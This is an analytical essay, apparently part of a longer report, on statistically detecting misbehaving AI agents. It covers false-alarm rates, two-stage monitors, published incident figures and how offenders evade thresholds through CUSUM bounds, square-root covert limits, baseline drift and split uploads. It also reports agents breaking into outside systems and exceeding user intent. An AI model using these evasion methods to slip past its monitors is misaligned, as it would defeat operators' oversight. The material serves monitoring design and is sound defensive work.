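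One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two detectors flag the same session. Suppose each has 90% detection and 1% false positives. If their errors are independent, both among harmful sessions and among harmless ones, the likelihood ratios multiply:

90 × 90 = 8,100

The pair catches 81% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones, which raises precision from 0.09% to 7.5%. A third independent detector would raise precision to 88% but lower the detection rate to 73%.

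Independence is a strong assumption. A nightly backup moves a lot of data, makes calls quickly and may contact a host that the agent uses for nothing else, so it could trigger alarms for volume, rate and destination at once. The combined false-alarm rate depends on how often the second detector also flags a harmless session that the first has flagged. Detection stays at 81% throughout the table.

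| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 500 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.08% |

Even a 5% overlap in false alarms between two detectors removes most of the benefit of combining them. A behavioural statistic probably works better combined with a content check than with another behavioural statistic, since a large backup is easy to recognise from its text. An operator can test a pair by running the second detector on a sample of the first one's alarms.

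The alternative is to raise an alarm when either detector flags a session. If the detectors' errors are independent, this would catch 99% of harmful sessions, but each day it would add less than one true alarm and nearly double the false alarms to 19,900.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has figures for two content checks in actual use. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and the same model then reconsiders them with more reasoning. Anthropic tested these checks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

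| | Harmless calls blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The filter's likelihood ratio is about 11. The second stage repeats about 5% of the filter's false alarms and keeps 89% of its correct ones, which multiplies the ratio by 19, to about 207. Even then, if one call in 100,000 were harmful, only about one block in 480 would be justified. The miss rate was estimated from 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

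### How often agents misbehave

Published misbehaviour rates for agents differ enormously, mainly because studies count different things. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that looks for common failures by coding agents. The system flagged 29.2% of about 42,800 sessions sampled from five weeks of real use. Most of the failures were ignored instructions or failed tool calls. Changes the user hadn't requested, which are closer to misbehaviour in the sense used here, occurred in 6.6%.

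Anthropic ran a search at the other extreme in 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It scanned 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal sources. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

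| What was counted | Share of sessions or transcripts | Precision of a detector with 90% detection and 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any failure flagged by Wink | 29.2% | 97% |
| Unrequested changes flagged by Wink | 6.6% | 86% |
| Break-ins found by Anthropic | 1 in 69 million | 1 alarm in 760,000 |

The last column treats each share as the true base rate, although some of Wink's flags are wrong and Anthropic's review may have missed some break-ins. The same detector would be very good at finding ignored instructions but very bad at finding break-ins. A high precision for "misbehaviour" may therefore be no guide to the cases an operator worries about most.

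Neither figure is a base rate for harmful sessions among customers, because Wink counts mostly ordinary failures and Anthropic's transcripts did not come from customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gets closer. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked an action in about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct. Anthropic also had a model grade customer sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Because the sessions had already been flagged, these percentages are a rough measure of precision for one kind of harm, not a base rate.

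The base rate of harmful agent sessions in ordinary use is therefore unknown, and one in 100,000 is only an assumption. An operator cannot work out the base rate from the number of alarms either. In the million-session example, the detector flags 1.0009% of sessions, compared with 1% if none were harmful. The operator would have to know the false-positive rate to within one part in a thousand to notice the difference.

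### What false alarms cost in practice

Companies already employ people in security operations centres to investigate large numbers of security alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 analysts. Participants confirmed that false alarms were very common and had to be checked by hand. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured rate.

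The interviews suggest that in most of these alarms, the tool had correctly recognised the activity it was designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation, as with the coding agents that Sophos saw decrypting browser passwords. A more accurate detector of the same activity would still raise these alarms. Analysts need context, such as whose machine it is and what that person was supposed to be doing. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that alarms with more context and a clearer explanation would reduce burnout and help analysts react promptly.

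Analysts also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of the security centre that had received them. 83% of the analysts' decisions were correct, but they could hardly ever justify them correctly. If people reviewed the alarms in the million-session example with that accuracy, they would confirm about 1,700 of the 10,000 false alarms every day, and seven or eight of the nine real ones.

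ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page document, reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents passes about 50 sessions a week to human reviewers, after an automatic second stage has removed false positives. Without such a stage, reviewers in the million-session example who picked 50 alarms a week at random would find a harmful session about once every 22 weeks.

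Some of the best data on unused flags come from banking. American banks have to report every customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. This is a fixed limit on volume, and most people who exceed it are doing nothing wrong. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, examined 167 million of these reports from a ten-year period. Law enforcement agencies had opened or downloaded about 5.4% of them through the main government portal. In 2023, they accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports through either the portal or their own systems.

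Access counts are imprecise because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the important details on a search page without the system recording any access. But few reports lead to a case. The tax agency's criminal investigators opened about 35 cases a year from them between 2020 and 2022, roughly one for every half a million reports filed. Other agencies mostly don't keep count of such cases.

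The reports are still useful. GAO estimates that 96% of agencies with direct access had used them within the previous three years, mainly to look up people they were already investigating. The IRS, the tax agency, says that nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in such reports. A flag with very low precision can help someone who already has a suspect, because it is more likely to be right about a person already under suspicion. Agent operators could likewise keep weak behavioural flags and consult them after a complaint.

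Stored flags still cost banks money to file and intrude on the privacy of innocent customers. The reporting limit has also stayed at $10,000 since 1972. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. An operator that never revises a limit on agent activity can expect the same growth in flags, probably within months.

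### Finding a cheap check

Fraud investigators have a good reply to the base-rate argument, which is that precision doesn't have to be high if checking an alarm is cheap. A check is worth making when

precision × harm prevented > cost of the check

A card issuer can text a cardholder to ask whether a purchase is genuine. If each text costs ten cents, including the annoyance, and stopping a thief saves $300, texting is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 3,000 is real.

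For agents, the same calculation is less discouraging than the precision alone. If each five-minute review costs $5, checking all 10,009 alarms in the million-session example costs about $50,000 a day, or $5,600 for each harmful session flagged. That is well worth paying if the typical harm is a stolen customer database, but far too much if it is a deleted draft. This also assumes that reviewers recognise the harm.

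A bank's text message about a suspicious payment works because the cardholder knows the answer, wants to stop the fraud and can reply in seconds on a phone that the thief probably doesn't have. The closest equivalent for a hijacked or overreaching agent is to ask its user. Coding agents already ask permission before running commands, with poor results. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. It also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

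The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that fits Axelsson's worry about operators who stop paying attention.

A behavioural detector could ask much less often, and about something the user understands, for example "Your agent is about to send 61 MB to a site it has never used. Did you ask for this?" Users seem to pay more attention to some questions than others, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. No one has tested whether they would answer rare questions about unusual behaviour more carefully, and the 17% for early requests suggests that rarity alone may not be enough. The question should reach the user on a channel the agent can't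 write to or answer through.

Another model can do the checking instead, as in auto mode. A false alarm then does little harm, because the agent receives a refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic points out that a false-positive rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session. Review by a model can be practical even when almost every flag is a false alarm. In Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, Claude read 9.2 million flagged transcripts to find seven harmful runs, a precision of less than one in a million.

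This kind of check reintroduces the weaknesses of reading text. In testing, Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the most serious of the incidents, because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. The auto mode classifier avoids some of these weaknesses by reading only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs.

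A malicious user is harder to deal with, because the text message goes to the offender, who will say yes. The operator can ask a model or a human reviewer, but neither knows what the user intends. The owner of the system that the agent is attacking could sometimes settle the matter quickly, if the operator can identify the owner from the record.

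## Offenders who adapt to the thresholds

Nearly all the detection rates in the previous sections come from attacks that did not change in response to the detector. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it and avoid detection entirely. The detector may still be worth having, because staying below the threshold limits how much harm the attacker can do. For simple detectors, an operator can calculate this limit.

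### What CUSUM allows

CUSUM (see "Detecting unusual rates and volumes") adds up each hour's count minus *μ* + *k*, never lets the sum fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds *h*. The floor at zero can only make the sum larger, so after *n* hours it is at least

(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) − *n*(*μ* + *k*)

If there has been no alarm, this is at most *h*. The total number of calls above normal is therefore at most

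*kn* + *h*

With the earlier settings of *k* = 3 and *h* = 30, the bound is 330 extra calls in 100 hours and 30,030 in 10,000 hours (about 14 months). Undetected activity can grow in proportion to time because an offender can add *k* calls an hour indefinitely, while *h* adds a fixed amount once. Stopping and starting cannot raise the total above the bound, which holds for any pattern of counts.

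A higher *h* lets larger bursts go undetected. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that strict limits on false alarms require a higher threshold, which makes on-and-off attacks more effective. When the operator of 10,000 agents raised *h* from 30 to 48 to reduce false alarms, the largest undetected burst in one hour rose from 33 extra calls to 51.

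Only someone who controls the whole count can reach the bound. A malicious user with their own account can make exactly 43 calls every hour, and the sum stays at zero. Someone who has hijacked another person's agent adds calls to traffic that already varies by chance. Siegmund's approximation gives the average time to an alarm in that case:

| Extra calls an hour | Average time to an alarm |
| --- | --- |
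| 0 | 590 hours |
| 1 | 186 hours |
| 2 | 72 hours |
| 3 | 35 hours |
| 6 | 10 hours |

The hijacker will therefore eventually set off an alarm, but so will every honest agent. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) distinguishes attacks that never raise an alarm from "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms only as often as normal operation does. Hidden attacks can do unlimited damage unless the operator adds other detection methods. An operator who expects a certain number of false alarms and dismisses them without looking would miss such an attack.

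Reducing the allowance *k* would shrink the bound, but an operator can reduce it only so far. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, derive a similar bound for an attacker who falsifies sensor readings. They explain that if the allowance is too small, the sum grows even in normal operation and causes false alarms however high the threshold is.

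### What a long total allows

Suppose the operator instead adds up all *n* hours and knows the normal average exactly. If hourly counts are independent and each has standard deviation *σ*, the total has standard deviation *σ*√*n*, because variances add. An alarm at two standard errors above normal goes off when the excess is more than

2*σ*√*n*

About 2.3% of honest agents would exceed this by chance. With *σ* = 10 calls an hour, an offender who controls the count can make this many extra calls:

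| Hours | Undetected extra calls | Per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

A total over a period a hundred times as long allows only ten times as many extra calls. CUSUM with *k* = 3 would allow about 30,000 extra calls in the same 10,000 hours. However, the long total is of little use until the period is nearly over, and an offender could make all 2,000 extra calls in one afternoon without exceeding the limit.

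Radio engineers know this relationship as the square-root law of covert communication. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender, Alice, who hides her signal in background noise to reach Bob without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. They prove that in *n* uses of the channel she can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* while Willie does hardly better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* grows, either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob cannot reliably decode the message.

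The proof also shows how much misuse no detector can find. For any detector, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate is at most the total variation distance *V* between honest and harmful records, which measures how far their probabilities differ. Pinsker's inequality limits *V* to √(*D*/2), where *D* is the relative entropy, another measure of the difference, which adds up over independent hours. For normally distributed counts with *e* extra calls an hour, *D* = *ne*²/(2*σ*²), so

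*V* ≤ *e*√*n* / (2*σ*)

If the total excess *ne* is 0.2*σ*√*n*, no detector using this statistic, whatever its algorithm, can have a detection rate more than ten percentage points above its false-positive rate. With *σ* = 10, that is 20 extra calls in 100 hours and 200 in 10,000. Using a different statistic might improve detection.

Both bounds limit extra activity rather than harm. A hijacker who wants to go unnoticed has to fit the harmful calls into that extra activity, but a malicious user has no honest work to do, so all 43 calls an hour can be harmful.

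### Uncertain and shifting baselines

The square-root law assumes that the operator knows what is normal. Suppose the operator knows only that an honest agent averages between 39 and 41 calls an hour. To avoid constant false alarms, it has to set the limit as if the average were 41. An agent that really averages 39 can then make two extra calls an hour indefinitely. Over 10,000 hours that adds up to 20,000 calls, on top of the 2,000 it could make under the square-root law. Waiting longer does not help, because the extra calls made possible by the uncertainty grow in proportion to time.

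Sobers, Bash and colleagues showed the same effect in radio in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016). If a jammer keeps Willie unsure of the background noise, Alice can send an amount proportional to *n*, even against the best possible detector. *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026) notes that natural variation in interference can also create this uncertainty. An agent's honest workload provides similar cover if it changes unpredictably.

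*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) shows that a sender, Alice, can send more without being detected if the watcher, Willie, does not know when she might transmit, because he has to watch for much longer than the transmission lasts. Similarly, an operator seldom knows which hours of an agent's record to examine.

Offenders can't fully rely on the operator's uncertainty, however. An offender who adds two calls an hour may not know whether the hijacked agent normally averages 39 or 41, and the extra calls would stand out if it averages 41. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) criticises earlier work for assuming the noise level that is worst for the warden, Willie. If Willie knows the noise only to within one decibel either way, that assumption lets Alice transmit at 46% of the nominal noise power. The paper averages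 over the possible noise levels instead. If Willie's false-positive and miss rates must add up to at least 90%, its formula allows Alice less than 4% of the nominal noise power, but this limit doesn't shrink as Willie collects more data.

An offender can also shift the baseline deliberately. The detector described in "Learning what normal behaviour looks like" raises an alarm when a day's count exceeds 1.5 times the median of recent days. With a seven-day window, four days at the limit raise the median to that level, so the limit can rise by half every four days. After 30 days, an account could be making more than 25 times its original number of calls without an alarm. With a 91-day window, it could make only 1.5 times the original number for the first 46 days. Comparing each account with a fixed early period, or with its peers, would reveal the change in either case, but would also flag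 a business that has grown.

Some offenders don't need to exceed the baseline. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that attackers can defeat sequence detectors by imitating a program's normal behaviour. Bash and colleagues describe a similar result in steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent files. A sender can avoid the square-root limit by replacing parts of a file and learning from many examples what innocent files look like. Operators of agent services should assume that a patient malicious user can learn what ordinary accounts do, because the user can open one.

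### Measuring the damage that goes undetected

A water treatment plant has the same problem when an attacker falsifies its sensor readings. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues first attacked a room-sized test plant without trying to evade its detector, and a version of CUSUM detected every attack. They then assumed an attacker who knew the detector's model, test and threshold, and who adjusted the attack to stay undetected whenever the threshold changed. The detection rate against this attacker is by definition 0% at every threshold, however good the detector is.

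They therefore proposed a different measure. For each threshold, it compares the expected time between false alarms with the most damage per unit of time that an undetected attacker can do. The better detector allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the water so acidic that it would damage the plant's filters. An undetected attack could do this in less than three minutes if the detector used a simple model of the plant, and in more than five if it used a better one. No detector could prevent the damage indefinitely. In another experiment, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by reporting a false water level. CUSUM could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, which is more than eight a day for one tank. A test that judged each reading alone could prevent a spill only with many more false alarms.

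The same measure can compare detectors for agents. Each of these raises a false alarm about once every 590 hours for an honest agent that averages 40 calls an hour, with a standard deviation of 6.3:

| Detector | Undetected extra calls in 100 hours | In 10,000 hours | Average time to detect a rise to 46 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly limit of 58 | 1,800 | 180,000 | 42 hours |
| CUSUM, *k* = 3, *h* = 30 | 330 | 30,030 | 10 hours |
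| CUSUM, *k* = 1, *h* = 63 | 163 | 10,063 | 13 hours |

The second detector would look best on a test set of past attacks that raised the rate to 46, because it is the fastest. But the third is only three hours slower on those attacks, and over a long period it allows someone who knows the settings to do one-third as much. A detection rate would not have shown this difference.

The measure works best when the amount of damage can vary. Urbina and colleagues point out that most attacks on information systems either succeed or fail, unlike attacks on water or power. Stealing a password is all or nothing, for example, though copying half a database does less harm than copying all of it. The measure also fails if an attacker controls every sensor and actuator, because the attacker can then make the readings match the detector's predictions exactly. An agent that writes its own log could do the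 same with its entries.

### Deposits just below $10,000

American banks report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day. This limit is public, so some people split their transactions to stay below it, which is called structuring. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general for the US tax agency, describes two basic forms. A customer may deposit, say, $9,900 on each of several days, or make several transactions at different branches.

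Congress made structuring a crime in itself. Prosecutors have to prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks must report large ones, and intended to avoid the report. They do not have to prove that the money came from a crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that they also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal, but Congress then removed that requirement.

The prosecution of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, shows how avoiding a limit can create a new pattern. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. John Dennis Hastert* (2015), alleges that he agreed to pay $3.5 million to compensate a person he had wronged years before and keep the matter secret. From 2010 to April 2012 he withdrew $50,000 in cash fifteen times, about once every six weeks. After bank staff asked him about these withdrawals,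 he began in July 2012 to withdraw less than $10,000 at a time. By December 2014 he had done so at least 106 times, for a total of $952,000.

That is an average of about $9,000 per withdrawal. Each was below the limit, but few people who need nearly a million dollars in cash would take it out in 106 withdrawals if there were no limit. In 2013, the FBI and the tax agency began investigating the withdrawals as possible structuring. Hastert pleaded guilty to structuring, and a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement by the United States Attorney's Office* (2016).

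An operator could look for the same thing in agents' records, for example an account with dozens of uploads just below a size limit. But most of the people whose money the tax agency seized for structuring did not resemble Hastert. TIGTA examined a random sample of civil seizures from 2012 to 2014. In 278 investigations it could determine where the money came from:

| What TIGTA found | Investigations |
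| --- | --- |
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Legal source, with a tax violation | 21 |
| Legal source, with no tax violation | 231 |

The money was legal in 252 of the 278 cases, or 91%. In 231 of those 252 cases there was no tax violation either, and the government kept $17.1 million from them. Most of the legal money belonged to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions and usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. In 54 investigations the owners gave a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had considered it.

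These figures do not mean that 91% of the alarms were false, because many of the owners may well have been avoiding the report, which is illegal whatever the source of the money. The tax agency made this point in a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. But if the purpose was to find money launderers and tax evaders, only 47 of the 278 cases (17%) succeeded, even after investigators had selected them. Evidence that someone is avoiding a limit is therefore only weak evidence of what, if anything, they are hiding. A shop may also deposit $9,000 a day because it earns that much.

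In October 2014, the agency stopped seizing legal money for structuring alone, except in unusual cases. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in the fiscal year that ended just before the change to 22 in the next. The Institute for Justice, a campaigning law firm, reported that annual seizures had risen fivefold between 2005 and 2012, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How a banking law ensnared former House Speaker Dennis Hastert*.

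The Treasury is now considering less uniform limits. It may raise reporting thresholds and take account of how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Some currency exchanges and similar businesses in Texas and New Mexico have to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). An agent operator could likewise set lower limits for new accounts or sensitive data, but an offender who can buy an old account would get the higher limit.

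### Secret and random thresholds

An operator can keep its thresholds secret, as Facebook does with the settings of CopyCatch. Secrecy helps against an offender who gets only one attempt. Someone with many accounts can try different amounts of activity and see which accounts the operator blocks, so a threshold stays secret longer when accounts are expensive and the operator waits before blocking them. Staff and published documents can also reveal a threshold, and a detector that works only while its threshold is secret may then fail without anyone noticing.

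Random thresholds depend less on secrecy. Suppose the operator draws a new upload limit for each session, with every value between 30 and 70 MB equally likely. If the limit were fixed at 50 MB, an offender could upload 40 MB in every session without raising an alarm. With the random limit, each 40 MB upload has a 25% chance of raising an alarm, and ten of them have a 94% chance of raising at least one. To be sure of avoiding an alarm, the offender has to upload no more than 30 MB per session.

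An honest user who uploads a 40 MB report once a year would seldom exceed the random limit, but would always exceed a fixed limit of 30 MB. An honest user who uploads a report of that size every week would raise an alarm about once a month. Random limits therefore work best when offenders have to repeat an action more often than honest users do. They also treat identical behaviour differently, which is hard to justify to a customer whose work stops. Using them only to select sessions for a second check would be easier to defend.

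### Detectors with different time scales

An operator can combine an hourly limit, a CUSUM and a yearly total, so that an offender has to stay below all three. The CUSUM with *k* = 3 and *h* = 30 allows 26,310 extra calls in a year. Adding a yearly limit four standard errors above normal would reduce this to about 2,400. If the counts were independent and normally distributed, the yearly limit would cause only about one false alarm every three years among 10,000 honest agents.

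Measuring over a longer period helps only until uncertainty about the agent's normal average exceeds random variation, which for most agents probably happens within weeks. Over a year, four standard errors correspond to 0.27 calls an hour, so the operator would have to know the normal average of 40 to within 1%. Hardly any operator knows it that precisely, because models and workloads change so often.

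A test for randomness can help without a longer period. The malicious user who makes 43 calls every hour never sets off the CUSUM, but is always above the average, while an honest agent's count falls below its average about half the time. If the hours are independent, the chance that an honest agent stays above its average for 20 hours in a row is roughly one in a million. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test of this kind to CUSUM, so an attacker has to offset deviations in one direction with deviations in the other. For an agent, this would mean hours with less activity than usual, which reduces the total excess. The test does not stop a malicious user from making harmful calls in an ordinary-looking pattern.

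### Statistics tied to the offence

The best quantity to monitor is one that an offender cannot reduce without doing less harm, such as the number of failed connections a port scanner makes or the volume of data a thief sends out.

If an agent can send at most 50 MB a day to unfamiliar hosts without raising an alarm, account A-207's 61 MB archive would take two days to send. A 200 GB archive would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years, unless the thief could split it among unlinked accounts with access to the same data. The limit can therefore make stealing a large database impractical, but it can't stop the theft of a password, which is far smaller than 50 MB.

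Comparing two quantities makes evasion harder if the offender controls only one of them. Urbina and colleagues found that when an attacker had compromised only one sensor, models of several related sensors limited undetected attacks better than models of single sensors. An operator could similarly compare the upload sizes in an agent's own log with the network traffic that the operating system recorded. An agent that hid an upload from its log would create a discrepancy.

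### Limits that need no detection

A hard limit blocks actions above a set rate instead of raising an alarm. It needs no baseline and no estimate of how many users are harmful, and nobody has to decide whether an account is malicious. The number of actions an account can take is at most the limit multiplied by the time, even if the offender knows the limit exactly.

The operator can also set a hard limit based on how much harm it can tolerate. Suppose an agent needs to read about 200 customer records a day, and the company decides that losing 5,000 would be serious. With a limit of 500 a day, a thief would need at least ten days to copy that many. That may be enough time for a customer complaint, or a detector that needs a week of evidence, to reveal the theft.

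The limit also restricts honest users whose work exceeds it. If the operator grants exceptions, offenders will look for accounts that have them. Because the limit applies to each account, an operator that lets anyone open a thousand accounts has in effect set it a thousand times higher.

Some systems can repair damage without detecting the attack that caused it. In Urbina and colleagues' simulation of a power grid, a controller that kept correcting accumulated errors eventually cancelled the effect of an undetected attack on the equipment, although the temporary disturbance could be large. Similarly, restoring an agent's permissions and settings after every task could undo a planted backdoor, but it could not reverse a data leak.

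### Agents that are not trying to hide

The calculations above assume an offender who studies the detector and tries to stay below its thresholds. An agent that misbehaves while pursuing its assigned goal usually has no reason to do this. It may openly upload a large file to an unauthorised host because that is the quickest way to finish the task. Detection rates on past incidents are therefore a better guide to future detection for these agents than for malicious users, provided that the model and its tools have not changed much.

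Agents that are not trying to evade a threshold can still leave records that look like evasion. If a service refuses a 60 MB upload because the maximum is 50 MB, an agent may split the file in two, as a competent programmer would. This resembles structuring, although the agent was only responding to an error message. An earlier obstacle would not prove the change in behaviour innocent, since Hastert also changed his behaviour after meeting one. American prosecutors have to prove what a person knew and intended, and an agent's operator would probably have to read the session to learn anything comparable about the agent.

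An agent could also adapt without anyone studying the detector. If a developer penalises alarms during training, this may favour any behaviour that avoids them, including the same misbehaviour in smaller steps. Keeping the detector out of training is safer. A developer who has already used it in training can compare records from before and after to check whether the agent's counts now cluster just below the threshold.

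## What happens after an alarm, and what agent incidents show

A behavioural alarm rarely proves anything by itself, so somebody has to find out what the agent was doing before deciding whether to stop it. Many monitoring systems use statistics that take little compute to select a small share of sessions, which a language model or a person then reads. Reports on two large incidents show how alarms arise in practice and how little they achieve if nobody acts on them.

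### Reading only the flagged sessions

The service in "False alarms when misbehaviour is rare" has a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful. If the first stage passes 1% of sessions to the second stage, including 90% of the harmful ones, the second stage has to read 10,000 sessions, nine of them harmful. That is about one harmful session in 1,100, compared with one in 100,000 before, so the second stage can make many more mistakes and still be useful.

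The table assumes the second stage flags 90% of the harmful sessions it reads. Its precision then depends on how often it flags harmless ones.

| Second stage's false-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |

Half of the second stage's alarms will be real if its false-positive rate is about 800 in a million. If it read everything, the rate would have to be 9 in a million.

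An operator has to measure this rate on the sessions that the first stage passes on. These are harder to judge than ordinary sessions because the first stage selects for large uploads, odd hours and unfamiliar hosts. A content check that wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless sessions could easily flag 1% of the harmless sessions that reach it from the first stage.

### Harm lost at the first stage

The second stage cannot catch a harmful session that it never reads, so in this example even a perfect reader would find only nine of the ten. The missed session probably has ordinary-looking counts, sizes and timings, as a password theft might, and a content check might have caught it easily.

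Nobody is likely to notice the loss either. The first stage discards 990,000 sessions a day, and one of them is harmful. Someone who read 1,000 of the discarded sessions at random every day would find a harmful one about once every 990 days.

Keeping 90% while passing on 1% is also a generous assumption. If scores follow the normal distributions used earlier, that performance requires an AUROC of 0.995. King and colleagues' detector, which combined system-call statistics with structural features and did not interpret any text, scored 0.850 on unfamiliar attacks. The table compares the two.

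| Share of sessions passed on | Harmful sessions kept, AUROC 0.995 | Harmful sessions kept, AUROC 0.850 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 70% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 19% |
| 10% | 99% | 57% |
| 43% | over 99.9% | 90% |

A first stage that uses the second detector and passes on 1% of sessions discards eight of the ten harmful ones before anyone reads them. To keep nine, it would have to pass on 43% of sessions, which would cut the reading by only a little more than half.

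One remedy is to pass a session on to be read if any of several statistics is extreme. This rule was bad for raising alarms because it nearly doubled the number of false alarms. It makes more sense for choosing what to read, since a false positive then leads to only one unnecessary reading. The statistics would probably miss some of the same sessions, though, because a session that looks ordinary by one statistic often looks ordinary by others.

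### Gate rules that choose single actions

A first stage can also select actions instead of sessions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) describes a framework in which fixed rules, called the gate, check each action before the agent carries it out. If a rule fires, a language model audits the action before it runs.

Some rules match a single action by its type, such as a shell command or a file edit, or by a pattern in the text of its arguments. Others also require an earlier record to match, for example when an agent has read sensitive data and is now about to send something out. The gate is only partly behavioural because many of its rules depend on what the arguments contain.

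The auditor reads the task, the pending action and the agent's recent records, including its reasoning, then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system blocks the action and terminates the agent after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

Zhang and colleagues start with one broad rule and a generic set of audit instructions. The language model that audits the actions also rewrites both over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms from training data. They accept a revision only if it increases

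*J* = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

They tested the result on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks not used in tuning. The agent did something unsafe in 81 of the runs.

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
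| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than auditing everything, but detected 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. Its lower false-positive rate is less certain, because the difference is four false alarms instead of eight among 68 safe runs, and the gate raised eight false alarms on a separate set of 33 safe runs.

It is also unclear how much the choice of which actions to audit contributed to the improvement after tuning. Before tuning, the gate sent the auditor more than 80% as many actions as full auditing did, but it detected less than half as many unsafe runs. Skipping so few actions can hardly explain such a large drop in detection, so much of the later improvement probably came from better audit instructions.

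Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the crucial action. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded only by the page element's number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

A further 14 of the 59 detections happened only because the auditing model's provider refused to process the text, which Zhang and colleagues counted as an alarm. If they had ignored refusals, the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%. Treating refusals as alarms is cautious, but which agents get stopped then depends on the provider's filters. One refusal disappeared when the researchers removed the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots.

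More than half of the test runs were unsafe. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, only about one in 8,000 of the tuned gate's alarms would be correct. At the same false-positive rate, a service running a million sessions a day would terminate about 59,000 harmless agents each day. An operator would need a gentler response, such as refusing only the flagged action and letting the agent continue, as Anthropic's auto mode does.

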